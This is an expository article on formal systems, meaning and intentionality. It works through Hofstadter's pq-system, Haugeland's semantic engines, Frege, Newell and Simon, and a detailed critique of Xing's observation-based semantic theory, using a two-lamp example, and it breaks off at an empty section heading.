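# Understanding and Intentionality in Formal Systems

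## Formal systems, interpretation and intentionality

A formal system is a set of symbol types together with rules for forming and transforming strings of symbols, where the rules depend only on the symbols' shapes. Chess is one, with pieces for symbols. School algebra becomes one once someone writes down its rules carefully enough, and a digital computer running a program is a formal system that operates by itself. Nobody has to know what the symbols mean for any of these to work, but people still read algebra as statements about numbers and the output of a weather program as a forecast. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades over whether a formal system could ever do this reading itself, or whether the reading always comes from the people who use it. Much of the argument depends on the definitions of words like "meaning" and "interpret", which different authors use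 in quite different ways.

### Types, tokens and rules

The word "noon" has four letter *tokens* (individual marks on the page) and two letter *types* ("n" and "o"). A *string* is a finite row of tokens, and whether a rule of a formal system applies to a string depends on the types of its tokens and their order.

In *Semantic engines*, an essay on the ideas behind artificial intelligence, the philosopher John Haugeland (1981) holds that the rules of a formal system determine whether two marks are tokens of the same type. In a fancy chess set every pawn may be a different figurine, but they are all pawns because the rules allow them all the same moves. Defining a formal system, on his account, means specifying the tokens, the starting position and the moves that are legal in each position. The system has to be self-contained (the weather and the price of the pieces make no difference), perfectly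 definite (there are no borderline cases of a legal move), and checkable in a finite number of steps.

Under this definition, what a formal system is does not depend on what its tokens are made of or what they might be about. Haugeland's example is peg solitaire, in which a player jumps pegs over one another until a single peg remains in the center hole. He then describes a game with two baskets and thirty-three dominoes, each bearing a letter and a numeral. A move switches three dominoes in sequence to their opposite baskets. This game looks nothing like peg solitaire, but each domino corresponds to a hole on the board, each basket to "full" or "empty", and every legal switch to a legal jump, so the two are formally the same game.

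### The pq-system

Douglas Hofstadter invented a small formal system for his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) to show how even a formal system can acquire meaning. The description below follows *Meaning and Form in Mathematics*, MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes on the relevant chapter. The system's three symbols are the letters `p` and `q` and the hyphen.

- **Axioms.** If x is a string of hyphens, then `xp-qx-` is an axiom. (The letter x isn't a symbol of the system. It is shorthand for `-`, or `--`, or any longer row.) So `-p-q--` is an axiom, and so is `--p-q---`, and there are infinitely many more.
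- **Rule.** Let x, y and z be strings of hyphens. If `xpyqz` is a theorem, then `xpy-qz-` is a theorem too. In other words, one may add a hyphen to the middle group provided one also adds a hyphen to the last.

A *theorem* is any string that one can reach from an axiom by applying the rule zero or more times. Here is a derivation of `--p---q-----`:

1. `--p-q---` (an axiom, taking x to be `--`)
2. `--p--q----` (the rule, applied to line 1)
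3. `--p---q-----` (the rule, applied to line 2)

There is also a quick test for whether a string is a theorem. A string is a theorem exactly when it has the form hyphens, `p`, hyphens, `q`, hyphens, and the first two groups together have as many hyphens as the third. Every axiom passes, since n hyphens and one more make n + 1. The rule adds one hyphen to each side of the count, so applying it to a string that passes always gives another that passes. Conversely, any string that passes with m hyphens in its middle group comes from an axiom by m − 1 applications of the rule.

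By this point most readers will have started to see addition, although neither addition nor numbers appear in the rules. If a row of n hyphens stands for the number n, `p` for "plus" and `q` for "equals", the derived string reads "2 plus 3 equals 5", and every other theorem is also a true sum. This interpretation has rivals, which may or may not be a problem.

| What the symbols stand for | `--p---q-----` becomes | Which theorems come out true |
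|---|---|---|
| n hyphens: n; `p`: plus; `q`: equals | 2 plus 3 equals 5 | All |
| n hyphens: n; `p`: equals; `q`: taken from | 2 equals 3 taken from 5 | All |
| n hyphens: 2 to the power n; `p`: times; `q`: equals | 4 times 8 equals 32 | All |
| n hyphens: n; `p`: times; `q`: equals | 2 times 3 equals 5 | Only `--p--q----` |
| each hyphen: Tuesday; `p`: horse; `q`: under | Tuesday Tuesday horse Tuesday Tuesday Tuesday under… | None, since no sentence results |

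The subtraction reading comes from Hofstadter. It differs in meaning from the addition reading, because `p` stands for equality instead of addition, even though "2 equals 3 taken from 5" and "2 plus 3 equals 5" are true in the same circumstances. The powers-of-two reading changes the numbers as well. The axioms and the rule give no reason to prefer any one of the readings that make every theorem true.

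Those readings share a systematic match between the theorems and some body of truths, which the horse reading lacks. Hofstadter calls such a match an isomorphism, and he thinks that once somebody finds one, the symbols "cannot avoid taking on 'meaning' of sorts". But he warns that this meaning is passive, so nobody may use it to add new theorems. The string `--p--p--q------` looks like "2 plus 2 plus 2 equals 6", which is true, but the rules never produce a string with two `p`s in it. A person who wrote it down as a theorem would be following arithmetic instead of the system's rules.

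### Syntax, semantics and denotation

*Syntax*, in the broad sense, covers everything one can say about a formal system without mentioning what its symbols mean. Rapaport (2017) traces this sense to the philosopher Charles Morris, who distinguished the relations of signs to one another from their relations to objects (*semantics*) and to the people who interpret them (*pragmatics*). Rapaport also cautions that some authors reserve the word "symbol" for marks that already have an interpretation. The pq-system's hyphens are symbols in the weaker sense, which does not require an interpretation.

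An *interpretation* is a function that assigns to each string of a language the things it can denote, and the *denotation* of a string is what it stands for under an interpretation. Each row of the table above begins to specify such a function. Chess has no interpretation. The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems* describes a knight's role, which consists of the moves the rules allow it, as a kind of "operational" meaning. But unlike the tokens of an interpreted system, a knight doesn't stand for anything outside the game.

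Syntax and semantics are separate, but a formal system can be set up so that they agree. In the addition reading of the pq-system, the axioms are all true, because n + 1 = n + 1, and the rule is *truth-preserving*, because if a + b = c then a + (b + 1) = c + 1. So every theorem is true, and a person can produce true sums by manipulating hyphens without thinking about numbers. Haugeland's slogan for this is "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". A machine can take care of the syntax, and Haugeland calls one that manipulates tokens according to a formal system's rules an *automatic formal system*. If it also has an interpretation under which its outputs keep making sense, he calls it a *semantic engine*, a term he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. According to Haugeland, the basic idea of cognitive science is that people are semantic engines too.

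Haugeland considers how someone could find the right interpretation of an imaginary machine whose makers left no manual. The machine prints strings of digits and arithmetical signs, such as `=5=1÷`, which is gibberish on the usual reading. Its fifteen token types allow over a trillion ways to reassign the usual meanings among them. One reassignment turns the string into "9 ÷ 9 = 8" and the machine's other outputs into equally false equations. Another turns the string into "1 + 1 = 2" and the other outputs into true equations.

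Haugeland has a good reason, beyond truth itself, for preferring that last interpretation. Suppose the machine has printed `7401` and stopped. We can't predict the next token from the shapes alone. But under the favored scheme the fragment reads "9 − 6 =", so the next token should be the one that means "three", which is `x`. An interpretation that supports predictions like this captures a real relation between the tokens and arithmetic. The argument shows that some interpretations are better than others, but not that exactly one is best. In the pq-system, all three successful readings would predict the next hyphen equally well.

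Outside mathematics, truth is too narrow a test of an interpretation, since questions and commands aren't true or false. Haugeland instead uses the test of whether the system "makes sense". If a robot's sensors add a certain token whenever a rabbit runs past, an interpretation on which that token reports a flaming giraffe is probably a bad one. If somebody asks for the capital of Illinois, the false answer "Chicago" makes more sense than an irrelevant truth of arithmetic. Haugeland admits that he knows of no satisfactory account of what making sense is, and he counts this among the deepest problems in cognitive science.

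Denotation also leaves out something that most people would include in "meaning", as the logician Gottlob Frege pointed out in 1892. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two names for the planet Venus. A woman called Ava might see the planet and believe that Hesperus is shining but not that Phosphorus is, because she thinks "Phosphorus" names some other planet. She is being rational but lacks a piece of astronomical knowledge. Frege distinguished the *reference* of a name, which is the thing it picks out, from its *sense*, which is the way the name presents that thing. The two names share a reference but differ in sense, which is why someone can learn something from "Hesperus is Phosphorus" but not from "Hesperus is Hesperus". A function from strings to denotations would assign Venus to both names and would not record their difference in sense, which hints that such a function might fall short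 of understanding.

### Intentionality

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. A belief that it will rain is about the weather, and so is a fear that it will. The word misleads people constantly. It has no special connection with intending to do something: an intention to go for a walk has intentionality, but so do beliefs and hatreds. It is also different from *intensionality* with an "s", a technical feature of words and sentences. ("Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals but differ in intension.)

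The modern discussion of intentionality starts with Franz Brentano, a German philosopher and psychologist, in 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* divides his view into three theses. The first is that states like loving, judging and hoping are directed toward things other than themselves. The second is that these things have what Brentano called "intentional inexistence", a phrase whose meaning scholars still dispute. The third is that intentionality is the mark of the mental, so all mental states have it and nothing else does.

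Brentano also noticed that a thinker must exist, but the object of the thought need not. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists, but someone can admire Sherlock Holmes, who doesn't. This led Brentano to wonder whether aboutness was properly a relation at all. Any theory that explains aboutness by a physical connection between a symbol and its object must also account for thoughts about things that don't exist.

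A history of Rome is about Rome but isn't a mental state, which seems to contradict the thesis that only mental states have intentionality. The usual reply distinguishes two kinds of intentionality. A thing has *original* intentionality if it is about something in its own right, and *derived* intentionality if it gets this aboutness from a user or reader. The American philosopher John Searle considered the intentionality of language derived. As Klawitter explains in *Intentionality of perception*, Searle held that the power of speech to represent things depends on the mind's "intrinsic" power to do so, and he therefore treated the philosophy of language as a branch of the philosophy of mind.

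Computers seem at first to be like books, in that their symbols get their meaning from people. In the Open University's example, a weather program stores a number at a certain address in a computer's memory and overwrites it when the program's rules require. Meteorologists use the number to represent the air pressure expected at a particular place on the Earth's surface, but the machine would run in exactly the same way if they hadn't given it that meaning.

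Haugeland states this case against computers fairly bluntly (their tokens mean only what people take them to mean) and then questions it. Setting magic aside, he thinks original intentionality has to depend on a thing's structure and dispositions in relation to its environment. A book pays no attention to its own contents, which is one reason people credit the opinions in it to the author. But if a robot acted on the opinions it contained, defended them against attack and revised them when it met counter-evidence, they would seem to be the robot's own. This is a reasonable challenge, though not a proof. It requires the skeptic to say what the robot lacks, and a skeptic can reply that behavior is evidence of aboutness but doesn't constitute it.

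### What a machine does when it "interprets" an expression

Computer scientists have their own use of "interpret", and it makes the whole question look much easier than it is. The standard statement comes from Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the lecture they gave on receiving the Turing Award. They define a *physical symbol system* as a machine that contains physical patterns (symbols), structures built out of those patterns (expressions), and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. They then define two further terms:

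- An expression *designates* an object if the system can use the expression to get at that object, either by acting on it or by letting its own behavior depend on it.
- A system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system, given the expression, can carry out that process.

Newell and Simon treat designation as a matter of access. Their model for it was list processing, a programming technique from 1956 in which an item in the computer's memory could be the address of another list. Given the address, the machine could read or change that list. Colleagues kept asking them where the actual data were, and found it strange that there were only symbols that led to other symbols. Formal logic had made progress by treating its tokens as meaningless, and Turing's machines operated on inert zeroes and ones. Programs stored in memory then let a machine execute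 its own data as instructions. Newell and Simon thought that symbols first stood for something in list processing, and that earlier work had missed this step.

These are good definitions, and ordinary computers satisfy them. A computer that prints theorems of the pq-system, for example, has an instruction in its memory to add a hyphen to the middle group and another to the last. It interprets that instruction in Newell and Simon's sense, because it carries it out. But it only prints the five hyphens at the end of `--p---q-----`, and no process in the machine connects them with the number five. So even if a system interprets its program in this sense, it remains an open question whether it interprets its output as arithmetic.

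Designation has a wider scope, since Newell and Simon place their systems in a world of objects beyond the systems' own expressions. A robot's expressions could in principle give it access to rabbits, but it is harder to see how they could give it access to Sherlock Holmes, who doesn't exist. In *Physical symbol systems* (1980), Newell calls it a hypothesis that symbols in his technical sense include the ones people use every day.

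### Three claims about a system and its symbols

People who say that a formal system "has a semantics" may be making any of three claims, and they often use an argument for one to support another.

The weakest claim is that the system *can be interpreted*, meaning that there is at least one function from its strings to denotations under which the strings make sense. The pq-system has several such functions. Somebody establishes the claim by producing one, which requires no change to the system.

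Saying that the system *has a particular interpretation* is a stronger claim, because it implies that `p` means "plus" and that anyone who reads it as "equals" is wrong. The function can't establish this by itself, because rival functions exist too, so some further fact has to select one of them. For the weather program, that fact is easy to find, since the meteorologists decided what the number at that address would stand for. Their decision does select an interpretation, but the resulting aboutness is derived.

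The strongest claim is that the system *interprets its own symbols*. This requires that the system itself make or use the connection between a symbol and its subject matter, and that the connection hold without a reader to supply it. Executing instructions isn't enough, because then every working pocket calculator would qualify. Showing that all the outputs are true under some interpretation isn't enough either, because that establishes only that the system can be interpreted.

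Almost everyone accepts that formal systems can be interpreted, and that users can choose one interpretation and build a useful machine around it. The dispute is over whether such a system could interpret its own symbols. Searle denied that running a program could ever make a machine do this. The best-known argument for his view is his Chinese room, in which a man who can't read Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook written in a language he understands. Haugeland was more impressed by the imagined robot that defends its opinions. He suspected that skeptics would do better to argue that no semantic engine will ever behave that well, which is an empirical question.

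## What an interpretation over a cognitive model consists of

A function from strings to denotations needs things for the strings to denote. The table for the pq-system could refer to numbers and addition because its readers already knew about them. To say whether a system could interpret its own symbols, however, we have to explain what the denotations are and how the system came to have them. *A New Semantic Theory of Natural Language* (Xing, 2017), a preprint, gives one very detailed answer. It builds every denotation, from a lamp to a friendship, out of small recorded pieces of information.

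Xing starts with complaints about two existing approaches. Logicians since Frege have worked out formal theories of reference but not of sense, so the objects in their models are bare points. A logician's model can put Socrates in the set of philosophers, but the model contains no description of him. In *distributional semantics*, by contrast, a word's meaning is a statistical summary of the words that occur near it in a large body of text. Xing objects that each new sentence about Socrates would then change the meaning of "Socrates", although the man himself hasn't changed since he died. (A defender could reply that a summary can shift a little and still pick out the same man.)

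### Primitive observations

Suppose a camera takes two photos of a motionless object in steady light. The photos may match pixel for pixel, but Xing counts them as different pieces of information, because different light formed each one. To keep such pieces apart, one has to note where and when each came from. Xing also wants the smallest possible pieces, so a photo becomes a collection of single-pixel recordings. This leads to Definition 1, under which a *primitive observation* is a sequence of four components:

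⟨world, observer, resolution point, obtaining result⟩

The world component is just a label, such as "the real world". The observer component identifies who or what received the information, and in what state (for a camera, its position, orientation, settings and the time). The resolution point picks out one minimal piece of what the observer received, such as one pixel. The obtaining result is the value recorded there.

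The *two-lamp model* illustrates all of this and is small enough to write out in full. A camera with two pixels faces two lamps and records at two moments. Pixel 1 shows red and then green, while pixel 2 shows green both times.

| Observation | World | Observer and state | Resolution point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | the real world | camera at moment 1 | pixel 1 | red |
| a2 | the real world | camera at moment 2 | pixel 1 | green |
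| a3 | the real world | camera at moment 1 | pixel 2 | green |
| a4 | the real world | camera at moment 2 | pixel 2 | green |

The camera stays put and nobody touches its settings, so the moment is the only part of its state worth listing.

### What goes into an observer

Definition 6 divides the observer component into a sequence of identifying labels, the observer's *resolution power*, the observer's state, and a mark that is either "actual" or "imaginary".

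Resolution power is a set of triples (p, d, m), where p is a parameter, d is the domain of values p can take, and m is a measurement system, meaning a function from incoming signals to values in d. The camera in the two-lamp model has a time parameter and a pixel parameter, each with the values 1 and 2, and a color parameter with the values red and green. Its measurement function for color maps the light arriving at a pixel to one of the two colors. What counts as a minimal piece of information therefore depends on the observer. For example, a black-and-white camera with 1000 × 1000 pixels splits a scene into a million pieces, and one with 2000 × 2000 pixels splits the same scene into four million.

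The theory connects to the physical world through the measurement functions. Xing takes these functions as given and doesn't try to explain how a signal comes to carry information about its source.

Xing holds that the first entry in a label is, in principle, always the name of a real person, because any information that people can discuss must have reached some person. The full label for the two-lamp camera might be (Ana, sight, camera), although Xing allows people to leave out "Ana, sight" when anyone who knew how the instrument worked could read it. The argument seems fine for human conversation, but it doesn't rule out a cognitive model made up of recordings nobody has looked at. Xing's informal description of a cognitive model mentions only "some agent" who acquired the information.

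The mark "actual" or "imaginary" lets the theory cover things that don't exist. Xing treats imagination as another kind of observer, which gets information from unreal worlds by conceiving them. Shakespeare is an actual observer of the world of *Hamlet* because he constructed it. A reader who pictures Hamlet dying at eighty is an imaginary observer of that world, and Shakespeare's observations settle whether the reader is right. Nobody has perceived the number ten or a point without volume, so Xing also places these in imaginary worlds that mathematicians constructed.

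This approach covers fictional objects such as Sherlock Holmes, which a theory based on physical access to objects can't easily do. But it mostly labels the relation between a thought and its object without explaining it. Under this approach, Conan Doyle's thoughts were about a detective because his imagination observed one, but nobody knows what the measurement functions of an imagination are.

### The observation axiom

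Under Axiom 2, which Xing considers the theory's most fundamental assumption, there is exactly one obtaining result for a given world, an observer with its resolution power and a state it could be in, and a resolution point. In the two-lamp model, for example, the camera can't record both red and green at pixel 1 at moment 1.

"Exactly one" result means at least one and never more than one. Xing stipulates that there is always at least one, so if the camera receives no light, the result is the empty set ∅ or some default value. For the second condition, Xing gives the example of a person watching a neon lamp whose color varies across its surface and over time. The question "What color is it?" has no definite answer. But if the person reported pure red and pure blue at the same tiny spot at the same instant, other people would suspect a problem with the person's eyes or mind.

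Xing also claims that the axiom is logically equivalent to the law of non-contradiction, but the argument looks circular. Xing reasons that if an observer A got two different results X and Y, then "A observes X" and "A does not observe X" would both be true. But "A does not observe X" follows only if observing Y rules out observing X, which is what the axiom was supposed to establish. The axiom seems better read as a condition on what may count as a single resolution point. If a pixel keeps returning two values at once, the modeler should split it into two finer points, as Xing does with the separate color channels of a color camera.

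### From recordings to objects

A *composite observation* is any set of primitive observations. A *cognitive model* (Definition 25) is a mathematical structure with many domains, arranged in levels, together with relations and operations over them. The bottom level is the set of all primitive observations. The next level contains composite observations of various kinds, the one after that contains classes of these, and so on. The main ingredients, with examples from the two-lamp model, are as follows.

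| Ingredient | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| World | All primitive observations with a given world label | {a1, a2, a3, a4} |
| Process | All observations from one world within a stretch of time and, at each moment, within a connected region of space | {a1, a2} |
| State | A process that occupies a single moment | {a1} |
| Object | A process that meets some further conditions | L1 = {a1, a2} and L2 = {a3, a4} |
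| Class | A set of elements from the level below | B = {L1, L2}, the lamps |
| Relation | A set of sequences of elements (a property is a one-place relation) | R = { {a1} }, the property red |
| Operation | A function from elements to elements | The function that takes R and B to the red lamps |

Xing sets aside the metaphysics of objects and represents each thing in the model by all the information that the model's constructors obtained from it. A lamp, for example, is a set of recordings. Processes are complete in the sense that if a second camera had also recorded the spot that pixel 1 covers, its recordings would belong to L1 too. Xing calls this "weak objectivity" because no single observer determines what is in a process.

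Xing offers some tentative conditions for when a process is an object and admits that they aren't sufficient. An object takes up space, usually has a clear boundary, doesn't overlap other objects (unless one is part of the other), and starts and stops fairly sharply. A shorter stretch of an object's existence also isn't another object of the same kind. Ten years of a person's life isn't another person, whereas ten minutes of a half-hour run is also a run. The people building the model decide borderline cases. For example, Xing expects no unique right answer about when a person begins, only whatever convention suits a community's purposes.

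Grouping is a matter of convention even in the two-lamp model. Since a process may move from one region to another, {a1, a4} is a process, and so is {a3, a2}. Someone who believed the lamps had swapped places between recordings would treat these two processes as the lamps. On either grouping, one lamp turns from red to green and the other stays green, so the recordings can't show which grouping is right.

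The entry for red in the table shows how relations differ from those in textbook logic. A logician would usually represent red by the set of red objects, but then it is unclear whether to include L1, which is red for only half of its recorded existence. Xing represents red by the set of red *instances*, each of which is a part of an object and contains only red results. The only one here is {a1}. Similarly, if Tom and Mary were friends for only two years, the friendship relation contains the pair of their slices from those two years instead of the pair (Tom, Mary). If the friendship was on and off, or showed only in certain actions, the slices can include just those periods or actions.

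### What a string can denote

Definition 33 adds a language to the model, with symbols that are also made of observations. A *concrete symbol* is a composite observation in some cognitive model, such as everything recorded from one written letter "E". An *abstract symbol* is a class of concrete symbols. These correspond to tokens and types, and strings are sequences of symbols. In Haugeland's account, the rules of a formal system determine which marks count as tokens of one type, whereas Xing requires somebody's cognitive model to contain the class.

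A composite observation such as L1 isn't automatically a symbol. Xing adds that people must also use it to refer to something else. If a theater lit the left lamp to announce that a rehearsal was in progress, the lamp would become a symbol without any change in its color or wiring.

Definition 34 is the central one. Let S be a language, that is, a set of symbol strings. An *interpretation* on a set of cognitive models for S is a function *I* that maps each string x in S to a set *I*(x), where one of these conditions holds:

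- *I*(x) is empty. In this case x has *empty meaning*.
- *I*(x) contains a single element, which is an element of one of the models. In this case x is a *single-meaning string*.
- *I*(x) contains more than one element, each of which is an element of one of the models. In this case x is a *multi-meaning string*.

Every member of *I*(x) is a *denotation* of x. A denotation can be a relation, an operation, or a domain element above the bottom level, so no string denotes a bare primitive observation.

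There are two easy mistakes to make here. One is to think that "lamp" has two denotations in the two-lamp model because there are two lamps. It has one, namely the class B, so *I*("lamp") = {B}. The other is to confuse having empty meaning with having an *empty denotation*. Xing's examples of empty meaning are commas and parentheses, which denote nothing at all, so *I*(",") = ∅. A string has an empty denotation when the empty set is one of the things it denotes. If that is the only one, then *I*(x) = {∅}, which has a member and is therefore not empty. On this scheme "flying horse in the real world" should fall under the second heading, because it denotes a class of horses that happens to have no members. (Xing's own wording wavers on this example, and in places the phrase has no denotation.)

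The definition doesn't restrict which function *I* is. A function that mapped "lamp" to the set of green instances would also satisfy it. So producing an interpretation in this sense shows only that the strings *can be interpreted*, which is the weakest of the three claims people make about a system and its symbols.

### Compositional languages and function words

Nobody could list the denotations of all English phrases one by one, so Definition 35 introduces languages in which a small set of strings determines the rest. A language S is *strictly compositional* under an interpretation if it has a proper subset S0, the *primitive strings*, such that syntactic rules build every other string in S from strings in S0, and semantic rules build its interpretation from the interpretations of those strings. Formal languages are usually strictly compositional. Xing thinks that natural language basically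 is too, with idioms such as "piece of cake" counting as primitive.

The semantic rules explain why a cognitive model needs operations. If every word in a phrase has a single denotation, the phrase should have at most one. A rule that takes given inputs to at most one output is a function, so some function must combine the words' denotations. Xing thinks *function words* (such as "with", "in", "all" and "not") indicate which function to use, while content words such as "lamp" and "red" denote domain elements or relations. Xing first offers this division as a conjecture, but later defines content phrases and function phrases by what they denote, which makes the division true more or less by definition.

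In "a man with a blue tie", Xing associates the preposition with a relation between things that touch or connect in some way. The operation takes the men and the blue ties as inputs and keeps each man with a part that stands in that relation to a part of some blue tie. A function word can also lack an input. "In America" denotes an operation with an empty place, which "the person" can fill to give "the person in America".

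Often no function word indicates how to combine two content words, as in "red flowers", so the listener has to know how. Xing proposes that conventions supply the missing operation, but conventions can supply more than one operation.

### "Red lamp", computed twice

For "red flowers", Xing proposes the set of flowers that are red at some moment. Applied to lamps, with R as the set of red instances and B as the class of lamps, the rule is

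{b ∈ B : there is an a ∈ R such that a ∩ b ≠ ∅}

A lamp counts as a red lamp if it overlaps a red instance. The only red instance is {a1}, which overlaps L1, since {a1} ∩ {a1, a2} = {a1}, but not L2, since {a1} ∩ {a3, a4} = ∅. So "red lamp" denotes {L1}.

Xing remarks that another intuition would make "red flower" cover only the flowers that are red for their whole lives, but doesn't write out the rule. A condition that Xing uses elsewhere, for trees every part of which turned green, does the job:

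{b ∈ B : there is an a ∈ R such that a ∩ b = b}

Now some red instance has to cover the entire lamp. {a1} covers only half of L1 and none of L2, so "red lamp" denotes ∅.

Doing the same for green requires deciding what a green instance is. Suppose any nonempty set of green recordings from one lamp counts. Then the green instances are {a2}, {a3}, {a4} and {a3, a4}, and the results are as follows.

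| Phrase | Overlaps an instance of the color | Has the color throughout |
|---|---|---|
| "red lamp" | {L1} | ∅ |
| "green lamp" | {L1, L2} | {L2} |

Under the overlap rule, L1 is both a red lamp and a green lamp. If only single recordings counted as instances, no lamp would be green throughout, not even L2, because no instance would cover both of its recordings.

If both conventions are available, then *I*("red lamp") = { {L1}, ∅ }. The phrase has two denotations, one of them empty, even though "red" and "lamp" have only one each. The ambiguity comes entirely from an unspoken operation. For Xing, the choice between such operations depends on context, and a full choice for every string would give an *effective interpretation*, with exactly one denotation per string.

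Examples like this are common in the theory. Under the overlap rule, "Tom finished the homework" would be true even if Tom had finished only the first problem, so Xing switches to a stricter condition that covers the whole assignment. Many English speakers would probably reject both rules for "red lamp", because they would use the phrase to mean a lamp that is red now or has a red shade.

### Denotation, sense and explanation

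Frege showed that two names can share a reference but differ in sense, so a denotation leaves out part of a phrase's meaning. Xing tries to capture the missing part by giving each phrase two kinds of meaning besides its denotation. The *sense* records how the denotation was built from other elements of the model. The *explanation* also records what each word contributed.

Write f for the overlap rule. The sense of "red lamp" is then (f, R, B). Now add the word "left", and let it denote the set E of all nonempty sets of recordings from pixel 1. "Left lamp" denotes {L1}, exactly as "red lamp" does, but its sense is (f, E, B). One phrase reaches the lamp by way of its color and the other by way of its position, which is close to what Frege had in mind. The explanation of "red lamp" is

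( ("red", R), ("lamp", B), ("red lamp", (f, R, B)) )

so it contains the words themselves as well as the elements they contribute.

These distinctions help with reports of what people know. When we say that Tom knew that the girl in the red coat had come, he may have known only about the event (the denotation), without knowing that she was wearing a red coat. Xing's analysis of "know" allows for both this case and the case in which he also knew about the coat.

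For single words, however, the sense is the denotation, because nothing has been combined. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" would have the same sense in a model where both denote Venus, and only their explanations would differ. Ava would then be ignorant of which word goes with which thing, whereas she seemed to be missing a fact about astronomy. Xing's theory allows a better answer because it lets different people have different cognitive models. Ava could have grouped her evening observations into one object and her morning observations into another, so that the two names denote different things in her model.

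### Truth, and a problem with falsehood

Xing wants to reduce the truth of sentences to the correctness of primitive observations. In the simplest case, an actual observation *directly verifies* an imaginary one if they agree in everything that matters, including the result, and *directly refutes* it if only the result differs. Differences in the observer labels and in the marks "actual" and "imaginary" don't count. A sentence about an event is true if every imaginary observation in its content has been verified, false if every one has been refuted, and otherwise undecided. A fourth value, "vacant", is for sentences such as "The flying horse in the real world is beautiful".

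The two-lamp model exposes a flaw in Xing's definitions of truth and falsity. Suppose somebody who wasn't there says that the left lamp was red both times, which contributes two imaginary observations. The camera's first recording verifies one of them and its second recording refutes the other. By Xing's definition the claim is undecided, although it is false. A worse problem arises if the content of "The left lamp was red at moment 1" is just the actual observation a1. That content includes no imaginary observations, so it is trivially true both that all of them have been verified and that all of them have been refuted. Taken literally, the definitions make the sentence both true and false, which contradicts Xing's theorem that such a proposition gets exactly one truth value.

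Letting a single refuted observation make a claim false would fix both problems, so this slip in the details is no reason to give up on the approach. Xing also presents direct verification and refutation only as illustrations of a larger topic.

### What the account takes for granted

For a string to have a denotation in Xing's sense, quite a lot has to be in place already:

- Some agent has to have collected the observations. It needn't have made them all itself. When Tom hears that Mary saw a falling star, the observations are Mary's, and Tom obtains them by decoding the sentence. But he can only do that if he already has an interpretation for the words.
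- There have to be measurement functions from signals to values, or else nothing fixes what "red" as a result has to do with light.
- The agent, or its community, needs conventions for grouping observations into objects, classes and relations, and for combining words that have no function word between them.
- People have to use the string to refer to something. Without that, a mark on paper is a composite observation like any other.

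The last requirement matters most for formal systems. Xing explains how to describe what a symbol stands for once people use it to stand for something, but takes that use for granted. The definitions don't address whether having all of these things would make a system understand its strings.

Xing acknowledges several other limits. The preprint leaves out vague, uncertain, incomplete and inaccurate information. A cognitive model can still contain a false claim, in the form of an imaginary observation that an actual one refutes, but it can't treat an actual observation as wrong, because Axiom 11 counts actual observations as true. If pixel 2 were faulty and sometimes registered green light as red, the model couldn't distinguish a red lamp from a green lamp recorded as red. Xing also takes no position on whether human brains store anything like a cognitive model, leaving that to cognitive scientists.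 The preprint offers no general method for building a cognitive model of a useful size, only suggestions, such as starting from typical examples of a class and using algorithms to find similar cases.

The preprint seems to have had very little uptake. Searches for its title and author find only the preprint and automated listings, not work that cites or criticizes it, though a citation index might show more. So other researchers have probably not tested its definitions much, and slips like the one about refutation may have gone unnoticed.

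### Logical models, mental models and conceptual spaces

Xing's cognitive model adds content to the models of standard logic more than expressive power. A logician can handle the temporary friendship by adding its start and end times to the relation, and Xing concedes that one can in principle reduce a model with many domains to a model with one. A cognitive model is still an ordinary set-theoretic structure, but its objects have parts that somebody recorded, so one can look inside L1 and find out when it was red.

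Despite its name, Xing's cognitive model is quite different from the models in the leading psychological theory in this area. Philip Johnson-Laird proposed that people understand a description by building a *mental model*, a small-scale representation with a structure that corresponds to that of the situation. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* illustrates this with two premises, "A is left of B" and "B is right of C". One mental model of these premises has the order A, C, B, and another has the order C, A, B. As *Causal reasoning with mental models* explains, a conclusion necessarily follows if it holds in all the models of the premises, so these premises don't determine whether A is left of C. Each mental model represents one possibility, whereas Xing's cognitive model records everything its constructors have observed or imagined.

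The theory of mental models also makes predictions that experiments can test. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) describes an experiment that gave participants two premises. The first was that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and watching TV, or Mark is at the window and looking out at the garden. The second was that Jane is kneeling by the fire. Most participants concluded that she must be watching TV. That doesn't follow, because the part about Mark could be true while Jane kneels there and looks somewhere else. The theory predicts this mistake because it holds that people's first, intuitive models represent only what is true in each possibility. Such results can't count for or against Xing, who makes no claims about how people reason. Psychologists have also tried to explain some of what Xing leaves to convention. For instance, *Episodes, events, and models*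 develops a theory of how people divide continuous experience into events, starting from the assumption that the result is a mental model of a sequence in time.

Peter Gärdenfors's *conceptual spaces* are closer to Xing's theory in one respect, since they also begin with measurable qualities. *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (2004) builds a space out of "quality dimensions", many of which come from perception, such as hue and brightness for colors. A concept is a region of this space. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) gives a formal version in which the region must be *convex*, meaning that anything between two instances of the concept is also an instance. For example, if two shades are red, every shade between them is also red.

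Convexity makes it easy to classify new things in a conceptual space. Xing's property red is a set of recorded instances, which alone doesn't determine whether an unrecorded shade is red. Xing allows constructors to select instances by similarity, for example by requiring a feature to lie within a given range. A range of hues is a simple convex region, so one could combine the two approaches. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* also allows "fuzzy" concepts, which would suit shades on the border between red and orange, whereas in Xing's models an instance either belongs to red or doesn't.

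Xing has the advantage on grammar and time. *Interacting Conceptual Spaces I* (2017, the same year as Xing's preprint) reports that nobody had yet found a systematic way to use grammatical structure within conceptual spaces, whereas rules for combining words take up most of Xing's theory. According to *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces* (2026), choosing suitable dimensions for abstract concepts remains hard, and researchers have made only limited use of conceptual spaces for concepts that involve time or goals. Xing at least proposes that "beauty" denotes a set of composite observations, each combining someone's observations of a thing with the feeling of beauty those observations caused. The meaning of "beauty" then depends on what observers can detect in their own minds, and Xing doesn't say how anyone would check that two people's feelings belong in the same set.

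## How far context and speakers fix one meaning

In the two-lamp model, "red lamp" has two denotations if a community has two conventions for combining the words, and ordinary phrases often have many more. People still understand one another because they usually know enough about the situation to rule out most of the denotations. Xing tries to capture this by adding contexts to the function *I*, which gives each string its set of denotations.

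### Narrowing by context

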